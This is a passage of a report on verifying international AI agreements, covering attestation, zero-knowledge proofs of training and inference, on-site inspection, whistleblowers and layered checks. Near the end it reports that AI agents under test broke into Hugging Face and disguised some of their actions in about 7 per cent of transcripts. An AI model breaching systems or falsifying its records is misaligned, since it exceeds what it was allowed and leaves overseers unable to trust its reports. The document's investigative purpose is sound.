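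AMD's Zen 5 processors have new features that hide more information from the software that manages a server. AMD's *SNPeek* presents these features as a response to attempts to infer secrets by observing a protected machine from outside. The features do not solve the problem of physical access, since the October 2025 findings covered processors with one of them turned on.

Stronger memory encryption exists, but it is hard to use for large amounts of memory. Intel's first version of SGX could use a stronger method because it protected no more than 256 megabytes. Server products often have to protect terabytes, and Goodin reports that the stronger method would make them much slower. A small processor that only checks and signs reports would need far less memory, so it might be able to use the stronger method.

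### The December 2026 cryptography statement

Attestation also depends on the mathematics of digital signatures. Anyone who could forge a manufacturer's signatures could produce false reports without touching the hardware. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the public cannot know whether the weaknesses affect attestation signatures.

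The companies wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers and use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Chips may take longer to change. Intel's attestation keys use ECDSA, a signature method that is not one of the post-quantum standards. Intel advertises post-quantum protection for microcode, the low-level instructions inside its processors, but this protection does not change how existing chips sign their attestations.

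## Cryptographic proofs of training and inference

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without trusting the chip that performed it, which suits rivals who will not accept each other's hardware. The prover runs the computation and produces a file that the verifier can check on its own computer. Solberg (2026) presents *Sable*, a system for proving what a language model did, and notes that such proofs are the only evidence about inference that rests on cryptographic assumptions alone. Anyone can check a proof at any later time, without having the weights.

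A zero-knowledge proof of training states that the declared procedure, starting from committed weights and data, produced the committed final weights. If W_t stands for the weights after step t, D_t for the data used in the next step and U for the training procedure, the proof covers every step of

W_{t+1} = U(W_t, D_t), for t = 0 to T − 1

The verifier sees hashes of the starting weights, the data and the final weights, but not the weights or data themselves. A proof of inference shows only that the model with the committed weights gave a particular answer to a particular question.

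Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out what such a proof must achieve:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can produce a proof that an honest verifier accepts.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Solberg calculates an error of about 2^-103 for Sable, or one in 10^31.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

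### From arithmetic to a short proof

1. The prover turns each operation into an equation that holds only if the operation was done correctly. Suppose a training step should reduce a weight w by a hundredth of a number g. The equation for the new weight w′ is 100w′ = 100w − g. With w = 250 and g = 300, only w′ = 247 satisfies it.
2. The prover commits to all the values in the equations, including every intermediate result.
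3. Random numbers, which the prover cannot choose, combine the equations into a few. If even one original equation is false, the combined ones will almost certainly be false too. The prover answers questions about them, and those answers form the proof.
4. The verifier checks the answers against the commitments. This takes far less work than repeating the computation.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, shows how a random check saves effort. To test a claimed product C = A × B, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and see whether

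A × (B × r) = C × r

For square matrices with 16,384 rows, computing the product takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications, while the test takes about 800 million. Proof systems do arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. With a prime the size of Sable's, about 2.1 billion, the test would have at most a one in two billion chance of missing a wrong product.

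An equation can hold in arithmetic where numbers wrap around, as on a clock, but be false for ordinary numbers. Solberg therefore had to prove that no value in Sable's equations gets large enough to wrap.

### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

The random test needs exact arithmetic. Its two sides add the numbers in different orders, so rounding, which also complicates re-execution, can make a correct product fail the test.

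One solution is to write equations for the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that each multiplication and addition then needs about 90 equations. A single matrix multiplication in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, would need about 5 × 10^13 equations. Proving them would take 1,024 GPUs 14 hours at the speed they assume. The model has 126 layers, each with several such multiplications.

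Most working systems instead replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The proof then takes less computation, but the model changes. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, picked the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of cases. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge and mathematics when converted. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so the developer has to deploy that version.

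Functions other than sums and products also take a lot of computation to prove. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, which requires a comparison. Provers usually handle this with lookups, in which they publish a table of permitted inputs and outputs and prove that each pair they used is in it. In *Certified but Private* (2026), lookups took 43.6 of the 45.1 seconds needed to prove a guarantee about a tiny network with three layers of 20 neurons. Language models need far more lookups. Solberg counted about 7 × 10^11 for 16,384 tokens on the 32-billion-parameter model.

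### Proofs of inference

zkLLM, an early system from 2024, proves inference for language models with up to 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes per proof. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves inference for the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best results came in November 2026.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
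|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s per inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | – |

The zkLLM figures come from a later measurement in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single GPU. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the work.

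FlashProve comes from Anthropic and several universities. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify "AI pacing requirements", among other uses. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the company has released the software.

FlashProve hides the model's weights, so a developer could use it with a secret model. By default each proof covers one token, the model's most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. That is enough for a multiple-choice safety test. At the reported speed, proving the answers to 1,000 questions of that length would take about two and a half hours on one NVIDIA H100.

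Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, including when the model stopped and how it used random numbers to choose words. But they are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model for Sable, and 71 to 93 times as long for FlashProve. The FlashProve figure compares proving with prefill, the fast stage in which a model reads its input. Proving every answer would take too much computing for a company, but a verifier could request proofs for a random one in 10,000 after the company had committed to them all. Even if proving took 93 times as much computing as inference, proving the sample would add less than 1 per cent to the company's computing.

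Song objects that models using whole-number arithmetic are a poor substitute for the ones companies serve. Song's system keeps ordinary floating-point arithmetic, proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation and allows for rounding within each piece. Its guarantee applies only when the share of bad computation exceeds a public threshold. Lower thresholds require more samples: 315 at 50 per cent and 2,073 at 10 per cent. The largest model for which Song reports a full measurement of this kind has only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds.

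### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step also works backwards through the model to calculate how every weight should change, then updates the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training runs are long and often use randomness, and that each step depends on the one before.

| System | What it trains | Proving time per step | Proof size | Checking time |
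|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Image network, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit (2024) | Image network, 3.5 million parameters | 328 s | 9 kB | 0.006 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Small add-on to a language model | 16.8 s | 4.1 MB for a full run | 0.18 s for a full run |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | Small add-on to a 13-billion-parameter language model | About 250 s | – | – |

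Liang and colleagues collected the Kaizen and ZKAudit figures. Proving time also depends heavily on the kind of network and on what the proof has to cover. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), an earlier system, zkDL, took less than a second per step on another network with 10 million parameters. Kaizen also combines the steps it proves, so that the proof stays compact over a long run.

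The two newest systems prove fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A developer can use LoRA to adapt a finished model but would not use it to build a frontier model from scratch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) groups its proofs into passes of 10,000 steps. Proving one pass would take 47 hours at 16.8 seconds per step, or 29 days on one GPU at VeriLoRA's speed.

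### The cost of proving a frontier run

Kaizen's measurement gives a rough idea of how long it would take to prove all of a frontier model's training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say such a run takes millions of steps. At 882 seconds per step, proving one million steps would take 28 years on Kaizen's hardware, even for a network with only 10.1 million parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters. If proving time grows in proportion, the proof would take about 9.8 billion machine-hours and cost roughly $10 billion at an assumed $1 per hour. Estimates of the cost of the training run itself range from $60 million to $120 million.

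| Basis for the estimate | Cost of proof ÷ cost of training | Cost of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen's time per step, scaled by parameters | 80–160 | About $10 billion |
| FlashProve's overhead, if training could match it | 71–93 | $4–11 billion |
| Overhead reported by Baker and colleagues in 2025 | About 500,000 | $30–60 trillion |

The Kaizen estimate is probably far too low, because it leaves out how much data each step handles. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run processed about 16 trillion tokens. Over a million steps, that averages 16 million tokens per step, far more data than a small image network handles. Faster hardware than Kaizen's would lower the true figure, but probably by much less than the extra data raises it.

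The FlashProve row is speculative for a different reason. The system proves only inference, and nobody has shown that proofs of training's backward calculations can be as efficient. Even at this optimistic figure, the proof would cost far more than the model, so a developer would have no reason to prove a whole frontier training run.

### Cheaper provers and better hardware

Proving times have been falling quickly. Solberg reports that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM. Commercial demand may help, since customers also want evidence that a cloud company ran the model they paid for. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up called Attestable has raised $20 million to build such proofs.

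For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the equations for floating-point multiplication have the most room for improvement. Simpler equations might halve the computation required. A mathematical shortcut like the random test above, adapted to tolerate rounding, could reduce it by a factor of 10 to 100, but developing one is still an open research problem.

Provers have also moved from CPUs to GPUs. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large with an input of only 16 tokens took 526 seconds on 32 CPU threads. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to prove each layer separately so that many machines can work at once, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Specially designed chips are another option, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips built for verification to take six to ten years to develop and install.

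### Proving samples of a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only parts of the training run, which would avoid most of the overhead. Before training, the developer publishes a hash covering the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results, while network taps independently hash the traffic between servers. The verifier then picks steps at random. The developer repeats them on its own chips and proves that the results match both sets of hashes.

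Ordinary re-execution requires a machine that both sides trust with the developer's secrets. With this method, the developer keeps those secrets and sends the verifier only a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

Within each step, the developer proves only a random sample of the entries in each matrix. With a sample of 4,605 entries, the verifier would almost certainly notice an error that affects 1 per cent of the matrix. Proving the multiplication would take about 7 seconds on the same GPUs, instead of 14 hours for a full proof. However, an error in only 0.01 per cent of the entries would have just a 37 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

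Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these changes would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mainly because the chips would have to produce identical results every time. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029.

The protocol depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward calculations for a language model with at least a million parameters in the chip's own floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done. If this is impossible, the protocol would need to be redesigned. The first version would also leave out reinforcement learning, training across several sites, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Many frontier developers now rely on these methods.

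Hardware faults are another difficulty. Chips sometimes produce a wrong number without signalling an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of these silent errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Even an honest developer could not prove that the affected steps were correct, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate, as with re-execution.

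### Proving selected properties

A verifier may care more about the finished model than about how the developer trained it. In Liang and colleagues' procedure, the auditor first specifies what the test will measure, and the developer commits to the model. The auditor reveals the questions only after this commitment, so the developer cannot train the model to pass them. The developer then runs the test and proves the result without revealing the weights.

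Proving time does not depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token text on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They measured the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the times, so they did not time complete audits on real models.

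This approach is suited to verifying that evaluation results are authentic. Unlike the confidential audits described earlier, it reveals the questions to the developer. A verifier therefore could not use it for a biological weapons test whose questions are dangerous, and would need new questions for each audit.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also propose including a running total of FLOP in each proof, so that a training run could not exceed its declared limit and still produce valid proofs. This would add almost no overhead once the proofs of individual steps worked.

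### How mature the proofs are

| Use | Maturity grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | Demonstrated | Experiments have covered both training and inference |
| Frontier inference | Demonstrated | FlashProve has proved inference for a 401-billion-parameter open model |
| Frontier training | Proposed | Full training proofs have reached only millions of parameters |

Proofs of fine-tuning with a small add-on are further along than proofs of full training and have been demonstrated at 13 billion parameters. To reach the next readiness grade, proofs of frontier inference would need a trial on a developer's own model, under the conditions in which it serves users.

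The designers have done most of the adversarial testing. Solberg altered every message in test proofs and tried several more targeted forgeries, and Sable's verifier rejected them all. The FlashProve team used a computer proof checker to prove that its protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. This rules out errors in the mathematics but not in the software that implements it, which the team has only tested.

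### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even flawless proofs of every declared training run would not rule out undeclared runs, a limit they share with attestations. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) therefore pairs zero-knowledge proofs with measures to account for undeclared computation.

Compute accounting could supply those measures, but the proof would need to be linked to the accounts. Song points out that a proof of inference shows that the prover holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. A state could therefore use a genuine run at one site to account for chip-hours at another. The network taps that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would help show which cluster did the work.

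The proof would also leave doubts about what went into the model. A commitment fixes the data but does not show that the developer has described them correctly. If an agreement requires developers to remove dangerous biological texts, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a sample of the committed data and proving that it flags less than an agreed share. The verifier would then depend on the classifier to recognise such texts. The developer would also need to explain the starting weights, which might come from an undeclared earlier run.

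A developer could follow its declared training procedure exactly and still produce a dangerous model. Liang and colleagues warn that even a test result backed by a cryptographic proof is evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee of safety.

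## On-site inspection and human sources

Attestations and cryptographic proofs cover only the computation that a state submits for checking. Inspectors inside a data centre can also notice undeclared machines and question the staff. Seven of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors, while only four include on-chip mechanisms.

### What inspectors can check in a data centre

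Inspectors would start with the host's list of chips and serial numbers. As with re-run records, they could check a random sample, and a few hundred chips would probably be enough to detect the problem if 1 per cent were missing. Undeclared chips are not on the list, so inspectors would also have to choose racks on the floor and check whether the chips in them appear in the records.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes an inspection procedure for the US government. Officials or accredited auditors would visit foreign data centres, with or without warning, compare serial numbers with those reported to the export control bureau, and record any discrepancies and the owner's explanations. The paper also warns that people can fake inspections, citing the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring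 to smuggle chips to China.

Between visits, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved or opened the machines. Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would point their own cameras at the chips. The cameras could also show whether anyone had changed the network equipment that limits what a group of chips can do together. Guards from both sides could watch the gates for chips entering or leaving.

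Inspectors can compare the wiring with the declared layout. Cankaya wants them to confirm that network taps and other monitoring devices are correctly connected, which doesn't require examining the inside of a chip. Inspectors can also compare power use with the declared equipment. If a site lists 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts, but draws 14, the host has to account for the other 4. Inspectors can also check job logs and staff rosters against each other.

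Inspectors can most easily confirm that chips are switched off, because chips without power cannot train anything. They could disconnect the power supply, seal it and leave a meter. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the owner of 10,000 idle H100s would lose $480,000 a day, which is a reason to accept more intrusive checks instead of a shutdown.

Counting hardware on site is rated "deployed" on the maturity scale because companies already do it. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites, for example, revealed the gap of 50,000 processors described earlier. Inspection of AI data centres by a rival state is only "proposed". Ansari notes that physical inspection is labour-intensive. The most demanding level of one published scale for AI audits adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but the scale's designers consider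 that level not yet feasible.

### Routine, continuous and challenge inspections

Routine inspections follow a programme. Gomes explains that their frequency at the IAEA depends on the type of facility, how much nuclear material it holds and how much passes through it. For AI, routine visits would mainly check whether declarations are correct.

In continuous inspection, people or instruments stay at the site. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The treaty allowed inspections for 13 years. A similar watch on a data centre would make it harder to remove chips between routine visits.

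A challenge inspection lets one state demand access to a site it suspects, even an undeclared one. This makes it the only on-site method that directly tests whether declarations are complete. Inspectors still need a lead from intelligence, satellite images or an informant to know where to go.

The treaties set very different notice periods. The last row gives the terms of a draft AI agreement by MIRI researchers.

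| Inspection | Notice or deadline | Annual limit |
|---|---|---|
| New START, nuclear missiles and bombers | 32 hours before inspectors reach the country | 18 per side |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, short-notice access | Usually 24 hours; 2 hours at a site that inspectors are already visiting | None fixed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | None fixed |
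| Draft AI agreement, challenge inspection | Host must grant access within 24 hours | 20 per country |

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors enter sensitive places through managed access, rules that let the host hide secrets unrelated to the inspection. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of inspecting them all. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

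Suppose inspectors suspect that an intelligence agency is training a large model in its data centre. The agency could turn off the screens and cover the labels that identify its projects, then let the inspectors choose racks, count the chips in them and trace the network cables. If the cables are too slow for large-scale training, the inspectors have some evidence against their suspicion without seeing any code. If the cables are fast enough, the agency has to offer more evidence, such as power readings or a re-run of sampled work in a sealed room.

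Scher and Thiergart describe a way to limit how long an inspector can see the host's secrets. The inspector reviews the code of a permitted job once while recording the chips' power draw, and afterwards sees only the power readings and checks that they still match the recording. However, the false alarms in Kimpson's experiments suggest that one session would not be enough.

### What nuclear and chemical inspections have found

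Inspectors have been most successful at checking declared objects they can count. The United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under New START, its 2010 successor, American and Russian inspectors made 328 visits before the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), most of which have been verifiably destroyed.

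Undeclared activity has been much harder to find. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but didn't discover its secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, even though part of it was in other buildings at a complex they visited. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material. According to Scher and colleagues, 144 states allowed such inspections as of June 2025.

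The IAEA detected cheating in North Korea. Samples its inspectors took in 1992 did not match the plutonium the state had declared, and American satellite images pointed to hidden waste sites. The agency demanded a special inspection, which it can request when its information is insufficient, but North Korea refused. The IAEA also relied on satellite images and documents from member states to uncover Iran's undeclared enrichment work.

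The OPCW oversaw the destruction of the chemical weapons stockpile that Syria declared in 2013. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. States could have asked for a challenge inspection, but none had ever done so by 2025. Governments may find even a strong inspection procedure too confrontational to use.

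*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA compares three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news reports, trade data and tips from other states. Analysts use all three to reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

Who carries out inspections depends on how many states join the agreement. *Who Watches?*, a study from Uppsala University, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95 per cent). In agreements among several states, the parties did so in 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body set up by the treaty inspected in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body in 21 per cent. An AI agreement between the United States and China would therefore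 probably start with the two countries inspecting each other, rather than with an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors who arrive after an AI training run may find suspicious hardware but little evidence of what it did. A chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that served a chatbot. Its working memory is lost when the power goes off, and the host may have altered or deleted the logs. By contrast, IAEA inspectors can wipe surfaces to check for particles of enriched uranium, which may remain long after an operator has removed the equipment.

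Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can watch a missile being cut up and subtract it from the total, but if they watch an operator delete a model's weights, they still don't know whether another copy exists elsewhere. Inspection is therefore better suited to verifying rules about a state's hardware than rules about its models.

AI development moves too fast for yearly evaluations like the IAEA's. An operator with 30,000 H100s could start and finish a 10^26 FLOP training run between two annual visits, so inspectors would need cameras, power sensors or records that cover the whole period.

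Governments may also be less willing to accept the burdens of verification. Mauricio Baker argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that AI security tended to be a relatively low priority for states, although this might change as the risks became more pressing. He still found significant similarities between verifying nuclear and AI agreements, including the need to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets and track dual-use items across a whole country.

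### Can access replace technology?

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that many ideal verification technologies are not ready, but argue that governments with enough political will can often substitute greater access, such as physical inspections. Instead of waiting at least two years for secure chips that report their own location, a state could let inspectors count its chips and install cameras now.

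The argument is convincing for facts that people can see. Inspectors can establish how many chips a building holds, whether they have power and how the cables connect them, but not what a running chip is calculating. To find that out, they would need the code and data, and a trusted machine on which to re-run some of the work. Access to the site makes this technology easier to use, but inspectors would still need it.

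Giving inspectors access to code also carries the greatest risk of exposing secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that model weights and designs could become some of a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. An inspector who sees them may remember a useful idea even if the host searches everyone at the door. Counting chips reveals less, but a foreign team might still learn how a company arranges its cooling and networks.

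Staffing would be a serious constraint. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.5 full-time workers, since a week has 168 hours. Covering the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts cited earlier would take roughly 1,500 to 6,000 inspectors, before allowing for holidays or travel. Not all of those sites do AI work, but many would need more than one inspector at a time. The IAEA, by comparison, has a few hundred inspectors. Cameras reduce the number of people needed on site, but people still have to maintain them and respond to alarms.

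Loss of sovereignty may be the hardest issue to negotiate. Krawec gives detailed hardware inventories a low feasibility rating because no central body has the power to demand them, although listing equipment is technically simple. Scher and Thiergart rate inspections and chip registries "High" because they consider the technology and assume strong political will. Both ratings are reasonable, since governments could send inspectors within months of an agreement but no government has agreed to receive them.

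### Inspection terms in a draft agreement

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has the most detailed public terms. It aims to prevent the development of superintelligence, and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. The researchers describe their numbers as best guesses. A council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks.

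Each state would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It would submit a register of locations, quantities, serial numbers and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors might need to be able to reach any facility from an international airport within 12 hours. States would announce chip transfers 14 days ahead, and inspectors could watch them. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction.

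The draft sets its limit at 16 H100s so that a small undeclared group of chips would be of little use. Using a fast 8-bit format at 50 per cent utilisation, such a group would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Ten groups networked with no loss of efficiency would reach 10^24 in about ten weeks. The draft therefore forbids owners to network small groups or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

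Declared facilities would be checked continuously by inspectors, cameras, external sensors and other methods. If these could not give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. This form of managed access might make the deal acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, though the researchers concede that unequal treatment could also make it look unfair.

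For training runs between the two limits, the developer would report all its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Either side could therefore delay the other's permitted research, whether from genuine concern or for commercial advantage. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

The terms for challenge inspections are weaker. The council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The inspected state would also have to accept the individual inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

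After the council's decision, inspectors could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it while the host prepared to let them in. Twenty-four hours is too short to remove thousands of chips from a watched building, but long enough to delete files. Each country could be inspected at most 20 times a year, so if a state had 100 equally suspicious sites and one held a secret cluster, inspectors would have only a 20 per cent chance of finding it in a year.

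The draft partly compensates by giving the United States and China everything the technical body learns, unfiltered, for use in their own intelligence work. Either country could then become convinced by outside evidence that the other was cheating, even if the council never approved an inspection.

### Outside access to AI companies today

Nobody yet inspects AI companies on these terms. Since 2024, government AI institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. They study how a model behaves, which does not require counting the company's chips or searching for undeclared training runs. The confidential evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined also covered a model that Anthropic had chosen to submit.

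In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Pre-release tests would therefore not have covered it. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for the investigation.

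Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents under investigation had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of those agents' actions and reasoning. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

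The investigators had planned one two-day visit but returned twice, first to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and then after pointing out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI supplied more data each time, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. It was difficult to establish that the data were complete, even though OpenAI cooperated.

The records were not fully reliable either. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions as others. The changes they found were small, but the AI systems had falsified the records without the company's instruction, whereas inspectors who read logs usually worry about dishonest operators.

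OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and it excluded earlier incidents during training and a later attack on its own infrastructure. It could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR could say whether anything important was missing. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its investigators stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions.

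A foreign inspector would need rights that the host could not withdraw, including the right to choose what to examine and to report an unfavourable finding to another government. METR's access depended on an invitation, and the auditors promised under the White House accord will work for the companies they audit. These arrangements may still be useful practice for an international agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called on companies to log cases of AI misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

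### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work on a secret project know things that cameras outside it cannot record. An engineer may know about a training run whose logs are gone, or about a second copy of a model. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among its verification methods because protected employees could credibly confirm or dispute their employers' claims. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, including those about chip production.

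Interviews can take place without waiting for an employee to come forward. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could question researchers who had worked on restricted topics, perhaps with an observer from the researcher's own government. The observer is meant to prevent misconduct but could also frighten the researcher into silence. Inspectors could monitor where such researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

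The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people work on the project. Suppose that each participant has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 participants, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 per cent. With 20, it is less than 10 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is invented, and a state could lower the real figure by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. Better AI tools may also let a smaller team run a large project.

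Scher and colleagues point out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards protect informants from their own governments. Their draft would ban retaliation, cancel confidentiality clauses that prevent reporting, and allow anonymous tips. It would also oblige states to offer informants and their families asylum and safe travel. The EU extends its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act, but these cannot protect someone in a military laboratory in another country.

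An informant can be mistaken or lie, and a rival's intelligence service might plant a false report to gain access to a sensitive site, so inspectors would need to check a tip against chip records or power data, or by visiting the site. A precise tip could make the 20 annual inspections in the MIRI draft far more useful, because inspectors would know which building to enter.

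## Combining the methods into a regime

Most verification methods work better in combination. For example, a tip from an informant is more useful when inspectors can compare it with chip records. Designers of verification regimes therefore layer several methods, so that a state that defeats one still has to get past the others.

A second check adds assurance only if it can succeed where the first one fails. Suppose power sensors have a 70 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run, and re-running samples of declared work has a 60 per cent chance. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss the run is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent, so together they have an 88 per cent chance of catching it. But both depend on guards who keep the host away from the monitoring equipment. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the host has bribed the guards, and bribery would defeat both checks, the combined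 chance falls to 0.9 × 0.88, or 79 per cent. More checks that rely on the same guards could not raise it above 90 per cent, but an informant could, because a tip does not depend on the guards.

Combining checks also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest reports and either alarm starts an investigation, about 2 per cent of honest reports will lead to one. Requiring both alarms would cut this to 0.01 per cent, but would catch only 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, of real violations. A compromise is to respond to a single alarm with a request for clarification, which takes little effort, and to send inspectors only when other evidence supports the alarm.

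Imperfect layers may still deter cheating. Cankaya points out that a state that cheats on an agreement usually wants to stay hidden, so one detection is enough to defeat its plan. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose five times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance just above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. The state could rehearse an attack in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment, but at the real site it would have to defeat every layer at once, on every attempt. The argument is weaker for a state that expects one secret training run to give it a decisive lead, because it may not mind getting caught afterwards.

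### The six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to establish that:

- the declared work really produced the declared models and outputs;
- the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require;
- the declared work accounts for everything that known data centres did;
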